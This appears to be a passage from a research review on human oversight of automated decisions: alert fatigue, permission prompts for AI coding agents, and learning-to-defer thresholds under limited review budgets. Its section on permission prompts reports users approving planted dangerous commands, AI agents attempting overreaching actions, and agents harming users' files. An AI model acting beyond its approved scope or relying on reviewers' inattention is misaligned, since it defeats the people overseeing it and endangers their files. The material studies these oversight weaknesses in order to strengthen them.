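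An expert can correct mistakes that most annotators share, but experts are expensive. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all the comments and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Having an expert check the unanimous comments would thus have changed fewer than one in 25 of their labels, so the money is better spent on comments that split the crowd. Discussion among ordinary annotators may be cheaper. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites a 2017 experiment in which crowd workers who saw conflicting judgements, with the reasons for them, were more accurate than workers who had no contact with one another.

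Researchers could also let annotators mark an item "unanswerable". Angluin and colleagues studied this mathematically after the failure with the blurred digits. In their model, a learner may classify an item either way if the person answered "I don't know", since a blur between 5 and 7 has no correct class. The option adds almost nothing to the cost of labelling each item, but its effect on real annotators' accuracy is not clear from these studies. Karamcheti and colleagues' gain from removing hard questions is only a loose guide to that effect, because they removed questions that models could not learn, many of which people could answer. Dropping unanswerable items can also distort a count. In the example of the hostile comments, leaving out all 1,000 deferred ones would give an estimate of 10% instead of 14%, so a researcher should report a range.

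Finally, a project can keep the full distribution of answers. If six of ten annotators call a comment hostile, the project records 60% instead of "hostile", and a model that predicts 55% is no longer penalised as if the answer were certain. This requires several labels per item and does not always change the conclusions. When Hakimi and colleagues re-evaluated their classifiers with probabilities estimated from all the votes, the classifiers trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels kept their advantage. A distribution helps train and test models, but a moderator or doctor with a deferred case still has to choose one answer.

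## Field studies of alert fatigue

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a few dozen or a few hundred cases. Professional reviewers may face a queue all day for months, and their accuracy can fall even if the cases get no harder. Hospitals, security teams and software companies keep records of how people respond to frequent warnings and requests from machines. These records show how a heavy load changes people's responses, but rarely whether the responses were right.

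### Three causes of decline

Strictly, "alert fatigue" means paying less attention to alerts after seeing many, most of them unimportant. People also use the phrase for ordinary tiredness after hours of work, which researchers call a time-on-task effect. A run of hard cases might also tire reviewers faster than the same number of easy ones. Each cause would leave a different pattern in a log of reviewers' decisions.

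| Cause | Accuracy would depend on | Accuracy would recover after |
|---|---|---|
| Few alerts matter | How many recent alerts were worth acting on | A spell of useful alerts |
| Time on task | Time since the last break | A break |
| Consecutive hard cases | Difficulty of the last few cases | A few easy cases |

A reviewer who has stopped expecting real threats would miss them throughout a shift, and would raise fewer false alarms because she dismisses more alerts of every kind. A reviewer whose only problem is tiredness would do well in the first hour and worse in the fourth, whatever the mix of alerts. To test whether a run of hard cases affects judgment, researchers would have to compare how well reviewers judge similar cases after five hard ones and after five easy ones, at the same point in the shift.

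Ordinary logs rarely allow such comparisons, because by the end of a shift a reviewer has worked longer, dismissed more useless alerts and seen more hard cases. Lack of time can also look like fatigue. Someone who receives twice as many alerts in the same hours has half as much time for each, even if she is not tired.

### What two streams of alerts teach a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of true alerts and dismisses 90% of false ones. The table shows her results on two sets of 1,000 alerts, one in which 2% are true and one in which 20% are.

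| | 2% true | 20% true |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts she escalates | 18 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| False alerts she escalates | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| Escalations that are right | 16% | 69% |
| Accuracy of dismissing everything | 98% | 80% |

Her skill is the same in both streams, but her experience is different. If she handles 40 alerts a day from the 2% stream, nearly half of her days will pass without a true alert, and five out of six of her escalations will turn out to be false alarms. She learns that dismissing an alert is almost always right, and she gets little practice at recognising a real one. In the 20% stream, she sees about eight true alerts a day, and most of her escalations are justified. The prevalence effect would also make her miss a larger share of the true alerts in the 2% stream.

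Ignoring alerts can be sensible. If 2% of alerts are true, investigating every alert is worthwhile only if missing a true one is more than 50 times as bad as having to do an investigation. If 20% are true, missing one only has to be more than five times as bad.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them about vaccines and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, meaning they dismissed them without following them.

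Researchers analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. These are relative changes, so a 30% drop would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

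Ancker and colleagues see this as evidence that clinicians struggle to pick out useful alerts among many uninformative ones. But acceptance rates can also fall without any loss of attention if clinicians act on the same number of reminders per visit however many they receive, perhaps because only that many matter or because they have no time for more. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, so one more reminder would then lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the margin of error of the 30% estimate (18% to 40%).

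The lack of a workload effect does not rule out tiredness either, because the researchers measured workload by counting patients and visits per year. Yearly totals cannot show whether a clinician overrode more alerts late in the day.

They also looked for desensitization, a gradual loss of response to one particular alert. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in responses followed by a decline. Patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. In a randomised trial they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

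*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no such trend. It covers warnings that a patient's genes make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 34% to 40% of these warnings each year from 2020 to 2024. But there were only 2,361 warnings in those five years, so they are very unlikely to have caused fatigue on their own.

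A more recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. According to the review, the study observed nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

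### Why an override rate is not an error rate

Clinicians are right to override many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, another review, describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode only the 44 insignificant alerts would make no mistakes, but would have the same 92% override rate as a doctor who overrode 44 at random and missed most of the four that mattered.

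Some alerts go off at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a new patient's medicines that appears if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished her part. Other alerts reappear after the clinician has responded to them. In the New York data, clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. They may have done so out of habit, or because a good reason for the first override still applied.

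The painkiller warnings suggest that clinicians use what they know about a patient. According to the published counts, they overrode 60% of warnings for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only 4% of warnings for patients who had not. Clinicians who clicked without thinking would have overridden both kinds of warning at similar rates. Some of the overrides for previous users may still have been wrong, because having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe for the patient.

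An average override rate can also hide large differences between alerts. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's system intercepted 97% of problem prescriptions that set off mandatory alerts, 54% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders. Adding thousands of reminders would sharply lower a hospital's average interception rate, even if staff responded to serious alerts as before.

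To measure errors, experts have to judge whether each override was appropriate. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patients' charts in which experts did this for drug interaction alerts. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from unimportant alerts than any override rate, but it doesn't show whether clinicians had become less attentive over time or were just distracted at that moment.

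### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, leaving the team's analysts to evaluate hundreds or thousands of false alarms.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of his team's alarms were false but that they still had to look at them. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts and another found 50 in every 200, a larger difference than between the two streams in the table above.

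Most of the alarms behind the 99% figure were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. A more accurate detector would still report it, so the alarms will stop only if someone tells the system which conditions the company has accepted.

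The interviews also suggest that false alarms don't always lead people to dismiss more alarms. Analysts who worked for outside customers tended to escalate a large number of alarms as a precaution, partly because they feared looking incompetent. If missing an attack would have far worse consequences for an analyst than escalating a false alarm, she may keep escalating even when she expects most alarms to be false.

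Alahmadi and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how many attacks analysts missed. They do describe one famous miss, at the US retailer Target in 2013. A tool detected the software that attackers were using to steal customers' card details, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. A single case cannot show how often this happens, or whether the earlier false alarms were to blame.

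*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, a 2026 field study, measured the accuracy of twelve employees of one security operations centre as they judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases, though they could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The figure does not show whether they would have done worse after a long shift or many false alarms in a row.

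Much research instead tries to reduce the number of false alarms that analysts see. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* surveys 119 publications on using AI to filter, rank and combine alerts. Removing 900 false alerts from the 2% stream would raise the share of true alerts to 20%, but a filter may also remove some true ones. If analysts caught 12 of the 20 true alerts before and the filter discards two of the 20, they have to catch 12 of the remaining 18, or 67% instead of 60%, to catch as many as before.

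### Permission prompts from AI agents

AI coding agents often ask the user for approval before they run a command or change a file. This is a form of deferral, although the type of action usually triggers the prompt, not the model's confidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't show whether users reject the right prompts. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who rejects 30 may have caught all 10 or none. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated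 approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which shows that they are willing to refuse. The contrast with single commands doesn't prove that people are careless with commands, because a plan is more open to disagreement.

Anthropic also directly measured how often people miss dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

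Alert fatigue would produce that drop, but so would time on task, since testers who had seen more prompts had usually also worked longer. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline accounts for few of the approvals, because most testers were not reading the prompts carefully even at the start. If they had caught 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874.

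Anthropic designed the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where destructive commands did not threaten their own files, so they might have been more careful at work. Unclear cases are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers chose plainly dangerous commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an agent sometimes tried to do more than it should. Participants in the ordinary human-approval group approved 40% of these overreaching actions. Another group wrote their own rules for the agent and saw prompts only for actions that the rules did not settle. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions in their prompts.

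The researchers warn that the rules did not necessarily make people more careless, because the two groups saw different sets of prompts. Reviewers' own rules may have already blocked the actions they objected to most, leaving the ones they were inclined to accept.

Paying attention to a prompt helps only if it contains enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but a user would have to open the script to find out whether it deletes anything. The paper examined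 only reports of harm, so these counts do not show how often review succeeds.

### A doubled code-review load

In many software companies, a colleague reviews each proposed change to the code before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

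| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. Yet the revert rate, the share of changes that developers later had to undo, stayed flat or fell slightly. If tired reviewers were letting more bad code through, one might expect that rate to rise.

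The flat rate is only weak evidence against fatigue, because AI review was replacing part of the human review. Suppose human reviewers used to catch 50 of every 100 defects and later caught only 30. If the AI reviewer caught 20 of the 70 they missed, 50 defects would still get through, even though the human reviewers had become much worse at finding them. The quality of the code submitted for review may also have changed, since the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI by the end.

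Reverts also miss many defects. He and colleagues point out that reverts don't capture outages or code that works but is hard to maintain, and that some problems take longer to appear. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and the revert rate can't support a stronger conclusion.

The silent approvals don't prove fatigue either. Reviewers who comment on three changes a month, however many they receive, may have had no time to examine the rest, much like clinicians who act on a fixed number of reminders per visit. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), an interview study of 24 developers with heavy review loads, found that the pressure can lead to both fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. To find out how much reviewers miss, a company could have experts recheck a random sample of silently approved changes, or plant known defects,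 as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

### Reviewing without the easy cases

Deferral removes easy cases from reviewers' work, which could reduce or worsen their fatigue, depending on its cause. If reviewers lose attention because few cases matter, a queue with a higher share of important cases should keep them alert. If they tire with time, a shorter queue should help. But if consecutive hard cases exhaust them, deferral may worsen their fatigue by removing easy cases that gave them a rest.

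Much also depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 easy scans at half a minute each and 20 hard ones at three minutes each, which takes 100 minutes. If software clears the easy scans, she needs only 60 minutes. If the hospital fills the other 40 minutes with more deferred scans, she reads 33 hard scans in a row in the same 100 minutes, instead of 20 with easy ones in between.

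The evidence on alert fatigue is indirect. Pesenti and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue in the galaxy experiment, but the session was short. In the Spanish screening programme, AI support and a lighter workload could have offset any strain from reading only the riskier examinations.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. They counted radiologists as burnt out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or on detachment from patients. After the researchers weighted regular AI users and the other radiologists to make the two groups similar in workload, age and other respects, 40.9% of the regular users were burnt out, compared with 38.6% of the others. Regular users had 17% higher odds of burnout than non-users, and those who used AI consistently had 39% higher odds.

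The 2.3-point difference is small, and a survey at one point in time cannot establish its cause. Before weighting, AI users read 131 images a day and non-users read 100. Busy hospitals may therefore have adopted AI sooner, and the weighting may not have removed every difference in pressure. The survey also covered any use of AI to interpret images, and radiologists who use AI this way usually still read the easy scans.

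Liu and colleagues also did not measure diagnostic errors. The article *Radiologist burnout* cites an analysis that linked burnout among doctors to twice as many patient safety incidents. Exhausted doctors may make more mistakes, but being involved in an incident could also contribute to burnout.

None of these studies gave reviewers the same hard cases with and without easy ones in between. Researchers could do this with scans whose diagnoses are known. One group of radiologists would read 40 hard scans in a row, another would read the same 40 mixed with 80 easy ones, and a third would read them with short breaks that take as long as the easy scans. If the group with breaks did as well as the group with easy scans, a hospital could let software clear the easy scans and let its radiologists rest for part of the time saved.

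## Setting the threshold when reviewers are few

An organisation with plenty of reviewers could defer every case that a person is more likely than the model to get right. Most organisations have too few reviewers for that, so they have to choose among these cases to stay within a review budget, the number of cases or hours that reviewers can handle in a period. The simplest approach is to defer the cases with the lowest model confidence until the budget runs out, but this can waste most of the budget.

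### Ranking cases by gain

For each case, let m be the model's chance of being right and h the reviewer's. Deferring the case changes the expected number of right answers by h − m, the gain from review, so

expected right answers = sum of m over all cases + sum of (h − m) over the deferred cases

The first sum doesn't depend on which cases the system defers, so with a budget of B cases, the best queue is the B cases with the largest gains, excluding any with a negative gain. Swapping a deferred case for one with a larger gain would improve any other queue.

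The threshold is the gain on the last case that fits into the budget. An organisation would lose that gain if it had one fewer review slot. If gains fall gradually down the list, one more slot would add about the same amount, so a manager can compare the threshold with the cost of a reviewer's time. If slots remain after the system has deferred every case with a positive gain, another slot would add nothing.

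When reviewers' accuracy varies from case to case, ranking by gain and ranking by the model's uncertainty can produce completely different queues.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Reviewers right | Gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| B | 200 | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| C | 600 | 98% | 97% | −1 point |

The model alone would decide 818 of these 1,000 cases correctly. Suppose reviewers can take 200 cases. Ranking by the model's uncertainty sends them group A and adds 4 correct decisions, while ranking by gain sends them group B and adds 50. Even choosing 200 cases at random would add about 10, because around 40 of them would come from group B.

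With 400 slots, reviewers receive both groups A and B, and the gain is 54. The second 200 slots add only 4 correct decisions but double the reviewers' work. If the heavier load lowers their accuracy by five points, to 47% on group A and 85% on group B, the gain falls to 34, and the organisation would have done better to leave the extra slots empty.

If accuracy falls steadily as the load rises from 200 to 400 cases, each extra case from group A adds 0.02 correct decisions but leads to about 0.05 fewer correct decisions on the cases from group B. The best load is then 200, even though the reviewers could get through 400.

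### Unequal errors and unequal review times

If some errors are worse than others, the gain from deferring a case is the expected harm from the automatic decision minus the expected harm from the reviewer's decision. Suppose a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 5 of 100 similar posts are violations. The model clears all 100, which does as much harm as 50 false alarms. Reviewers find four of the violations and wrongly flag 12 harmless posts, which does as much harm as 22 false alarms. They are less accurate than the model (87% against 95%), but deferring these posts still reduces the harm by more than half.

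When the budget is in minutes, the system should rank cases by gain per minute. For example, reviewers might have 600 minutes for two groups of 200 cases. In one group, a review takes five minutes and raises accuracy by 25 percentage points, and in the other it takes one minute and raises accuracy by 10 points. If the system ranks by gain alone, reviewers spend all their time on 120 of the slow cases and add 30 correct decisions. If the system ranks by gain per minute, they review all 200 quick cases and 80 slow ones, and add 40.

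### Predicting where doctors will err

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) presented an early and general version of the ranking rule in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They argued that an organisation should predict both the model's errors and people's errors on each case, and divide human effort accordingly. Their data were photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic damage to decide whether a patient needs to see a specialist.

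Several doctors independently graded each test photograph, and a group of doctors then discussed it and agreed on a reference label. The researchers could therefore calculate the share of doctors who had misjudged each photograph. The model's overall error rate was about 4%, compared with 5.5% for the doctors, but the doctors were less likely than the model to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs. What the paper calls optimal triage reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

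To predict errors on new photographs, the researchers trained one network to identify photographs that doctors would disagree about, and another to identify those where the model would disagree with doctors. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, assigned the model those where its predicted advantage was greatest, and divided the doctors' effort among the rest. If the budget is one doctor's grade per photograph and the model grades half of the photographs, two doctors can grade each of the others. Part of the improvement came from these extra opinions.

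This arrangement made fewer errors than either the model or the doctors alone. Ranking by the model's uncertainty also reduced errors, but by less. Ranking by the actual error rates, which a hospital would not know in advance, worked much better than either. Better predictions of who will err could therefore help more than a slightly better diagnostic model.

One weakness is that the first network learned from disagreement rather than error. If all the doctors misread a photograph in the same way, the network learns to rate it as easy for them.

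The model made no errors on the 44% of photographs where its predicted advantage was greatest. Raghu and colleagues point out that automating such cases makes sense even for an organisation that considers a machine's error much worse than a person's. But the model could still make errors on such cases later. After 500 photographs without an error, for example, the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%.

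The grades came from real doctors, which makes this stronger evidence than a simulation with invented reviewers. But the doctors had not worked through a queue of deferred cases, so the results cannot show whether they would have judged the same photographs differently in one or under a heavier load.

### Dividing cases among a team

Reviewers have different strengths, and each has limited time. A rule that sent every case to the person most likely to judge it correctly might give one excellent reviewer the whole queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF that assigns cases within each reviewer's limit.

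In DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a second model estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, all at once to get the best expected result within everyone's capacity. Training gives more weight to cases where an error would be expensive. The second model learns from the whole team's past decisions and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it needs only one analyst's answer per case, not every analyst's.

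The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. Another model flagged suspicious applications. The classifier and nine simulated analysts each decided a tenth of these alerts. The table shows the costs in one setting, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and wrongly rejecting an honest customer as 0.057.

| How the alerts are decided | Cost per 100 alerts |
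|---|---|
| Reject every application | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Earlier learned method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in weighted errors. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier learned method in five of six settings. In the sixth, where a missed fraud counted as much as 88 wrongly rejected customers, it did no better than random assignment. With that weighting, its estimates were worse than chance at distinguishing the analysts' right decisions from their wrong ones. A ranking by gain depends on such estimates, so it is unreliable when they are poor.

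The simulated analysts were more likely to err on some applications than others, which is more realistic than giving them the same error rate everywhere. But their errors followed a formula, and real analysts' errors may have less of a pattern for a model to learn. The test also fixed the classifier's share of cases at a tenth, so it shows how well DeCCaF divides cases among decision-makers, but not how many cases an organisation should defer.

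Alves and colleagues also warn that performance reviews can mislead. If the system gives a highly skilled analyst the hardest cases, her accuracy will fall because of this selection effect, and she may look worse than analysts with easier cases. They propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time and comparing analysts on those.

### Deferring less to a tired reviewer

If reviewers tire, as some of the field studies suggest, the gain from deferring a case depends on when they receive it. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) proposed FALCON, a system that accounts for both the current case and the number of cases the reviewer has already judged in the session.

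FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. It receives a reward for each right answer, whether from the model or the reviewer, and a penalty if the number of deferrals falls outside a set range. Because each deferral tires the simulated reviewer, the system can learn to decide a case itself to preserve the reviewer's accuracy on later ones.

The researchers assumed that a reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. For the pictures of everyday objects, for instance, accuracy began at 70–90%, peaked at 80–100% and could eventually fall to 40–50%. The scores below are roughly the combined accuracy of the model and the reviewer, averaged over all levels of coverage.

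| Images | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs expressing emotions | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The researchers also used the everyday objects to test FALCON on fatigue patterns they had not specifically trained it for. It led by about 2.5 points when the reviewer's accuracy stayed above 80%, and by more than 4 points under both normal and rapid fatigue.

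These results depend on the assumed curves. In the simulation, the reviewer's chance of being wrong depends only on the workload, so a tired reviewer is as accurate on a blurred slide as on a clear one. This leaves out the main difficulty with deferred cases, which is that they are selected for being hard and the reviewer may be less accurate on them. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and doesn't let the reviewer recover until the next session, so FALCON cannot learn when a break would help.

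One test, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a real-world human study, used no new reviewers. They took a curve from a 1997 study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to the images of colon tissue. FALCON again did best. The test makes the assumed size of the decline more plausible, but doesn't show how people would respond to FALCON's queue.

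An organisation could start more simply by measuring its reviewers' accuracy on similar cases at different points in a shift and, if accuracy falls, deferring fewer cases towards the end.

### Why a fixed threshold produces an uneven queue

A fixed confidence threshold does not limit the number of cases that the system defers. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts an hour and defers 10% of them, and its moderators can review 120 an hour. After a major news event, the number of posts doubles for three hours. The system now defers 200 posts an hour, and a backlog of 240 builds up. Posts deferred at the end of the three hours wait two hours for review, and the moderators need another 12 hours to clear the backlog. Before the event, the same threshold left the moderators with time to review 20 more posts an hour.

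Deferred posts may increase even faster than total posts if the event produces unfamiliar material. Reviewers' hours also vary because of nights, holidays and illness.

Long queues also form without any unusual event when managers try to keep reviewers busy all the time. In the standard model of one reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is the average review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If reviews average five minutes, cases take an average of 25 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 100 minutes when she is busy 95% of the time.

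How much a delay matters depends on what happens to the case in the meantime. A threat left online can do harm for as long as people see it, and a patient may get treatment too late. A correct decision does little good after most people have seen the post, so review helps less as the queue grows.

### Thresholds that respond to the backlog

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) replaces the fixed threshold with a rule that weighs the benefit of a review against the congestion it causes. It cites 2023 figures showing that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

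Their system first estimates the loss that deciding without human review would cause over a post's lifetime, and multiplies it by a weight. It defers the post if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Suppose the expected loss for one type of post is 0.1 an hour over 100 hours, and the weight is 2. The system then defers posts of this type as long as 20 or fewer are waiting. When a moderator becomes free, the system picks the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly moderators can review each type.

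The expected loss is a better guide for choosing which posts to review than whether a type of post is harmful on average. For example, every post of one type might be very slightly beneficial, while half the posts of another type do 10 units of harm and the other half do 12 units of good. A rule that uses only the average would send the first type to moderators first, because its average is closer to the borderline. But reviewing it would change nothing, because every post should stay up. For the second type, leaving every post up causes an average loss of 5 units per post that a review could prevent.

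Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how far their system can fall short of a benchmark with the same review capacity. The limit grows with the square root of the posts' maximum lifetime, so it would rise about tenfold if posts stayed relevant 100 times as long. With software alone or people alone, the shortfall can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. In simulations with synthetic data, their system also did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. Both results assume that moderators always recognise a post's true harm.

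*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit penalty for waiting. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either accepts each answer or sends the question to an expert. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round, and at most eight questions can wait.

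The system defers a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the combined penalties for review and extra waiting. The threshold is easy to calculate for the last round, when no more questions will arrive. With an empty queue, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below 69%. With three questions waiting, the threshold falls to 44%, and with seven waiting it falls to 9%. In earlier rounds the thresholds are no higher, because a deferred question may also delay later ones.

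The researchers measured the language model's confidence by asking each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on two sets of mathematics questions but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models in the main experiments was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

The system therefore learns the true accuracy at each confidence level from the experts' answers. On the medical questions, a rule that took the confidence scores at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning system. On the mathematics questions, the same rule was competitive with the standard version. Accounting for the queue mattered only when experts could not answer each question before the next round.

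The experiments used real questions and real answers from language models, but they simulated the queue and assumed that the experts were always right. Saketos and colleagues suggest that experts may take longer to review questions on which the model has low confidence. If experts also make more mistakes on them, the benefit of deferring is smaller than the experiments indicate.

### Estimating reviewers' accuracy

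A system that learns only from deferred cases can get stuck with a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its answers at some confidence level. Experts will find the first three correct more than one time in five. A system that uses this observed rate as its estimate will then set the model's accuracy at 100% and stop deferring such answers, so it will get no more expert reviews to correct the error.

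Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy until they have more evidence. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for posts of types on which the system needs more data. But both methods treat the reviewer's answer as the truth, so they can measure how often the model is wrong but not how often the reviewer is.

Ranking cases by gain requires both figures, including for cases the system usually keeps. An organisation can get them by reserving a few review slots for a random sample of all cases and auditing the decisions, as described for content moderation.

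Such a sample can reduce the number of correct decisions only slightly. In the example with groups A, B and C, reserving 10 of 200 daily slots would mean about two fewer correct decisions a day. After 100 days, the organisation would have 1,000 audited cases, including about 200 each from groups A and B.

The number of audited cases needed depends on the size of the gain. If the model's and the reviewers' errors are independent, about 50 audited cases from group B give an estimated gain of 25 points with a margin of error of 16 points, enough to show that review helps. Group A's gain is only 2 points, and reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 4,800 cases. The decision about group A matters much less, though, because wrongly keeping or deferring a group with a gain near zero changes few outcomes.

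Dividing the cases into many small groups can also make review look useful where it isn't. Suppose review has no true benefit in any of ten groups, and the organisation audits 50 cases from each. If people and the model disagree on half of the cases, the best-looking group will typically show a gain of about 15 points by chance. Choosing groups with one half of the sample and measuring their gains with the other half prevents this overestimate. Learning from the whole team at once, as DeCCaF does, also makes better use of the few answers each person gives.

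An organisation could measure how workload affects reviewers' accuracy by varying the number of cases at random, for example by sending 200 on some days and 300 on others, and comparing accuracy on the sampled cases. An audit at the usual workload cannot show this effect. The measured change would replace the five-point drop assumed in the example. The organisation should keep auditing after it changes the threshold, because reviewers, models and cases all change over time.

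### When neither the model nor the reviewer is reliable

In group A, both the model and the reviewers are right only about half the time. A single ordinary review barely helps, so an organisation should consider other ways to handle these cases.

A second or third reviewer is unlikely to help much. If each reviewer has a 52% chance of being right on any given case and they err independently, a majority of three is right 53% of the time. The labelling studies showed that voting can even lower accuracy on cases that most people misjudge.

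Extra opinions are more useful in group B. If reviewers err independently, taking the majority of three opinions would raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. An organisation could ask for a second opinion on every case and a third only when the first two disagree. That would take about 236 extra reviews and add 14 correct decisions. The gain is 0.06 correct decisions per review, three times the gain from giving a case in group A its first review. Organisations should therefore allocate first reviews and second opinions from the same budget, as in Raghu and colleagues' framework.

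More information could make a bigger difference in group A. Suppose an ordinary review takes two minutes, and spending five more minutes on a patient's earlier records would raise reviewers' accuracy from 52% to 80%. The gain would rise from 1 point per minute to about 4. That would make these cases worth reviewing, though still after group B, where a two-minute review gains 12.5 points per minute. Extra time will not help if the missing information does not exist or arrives too late.

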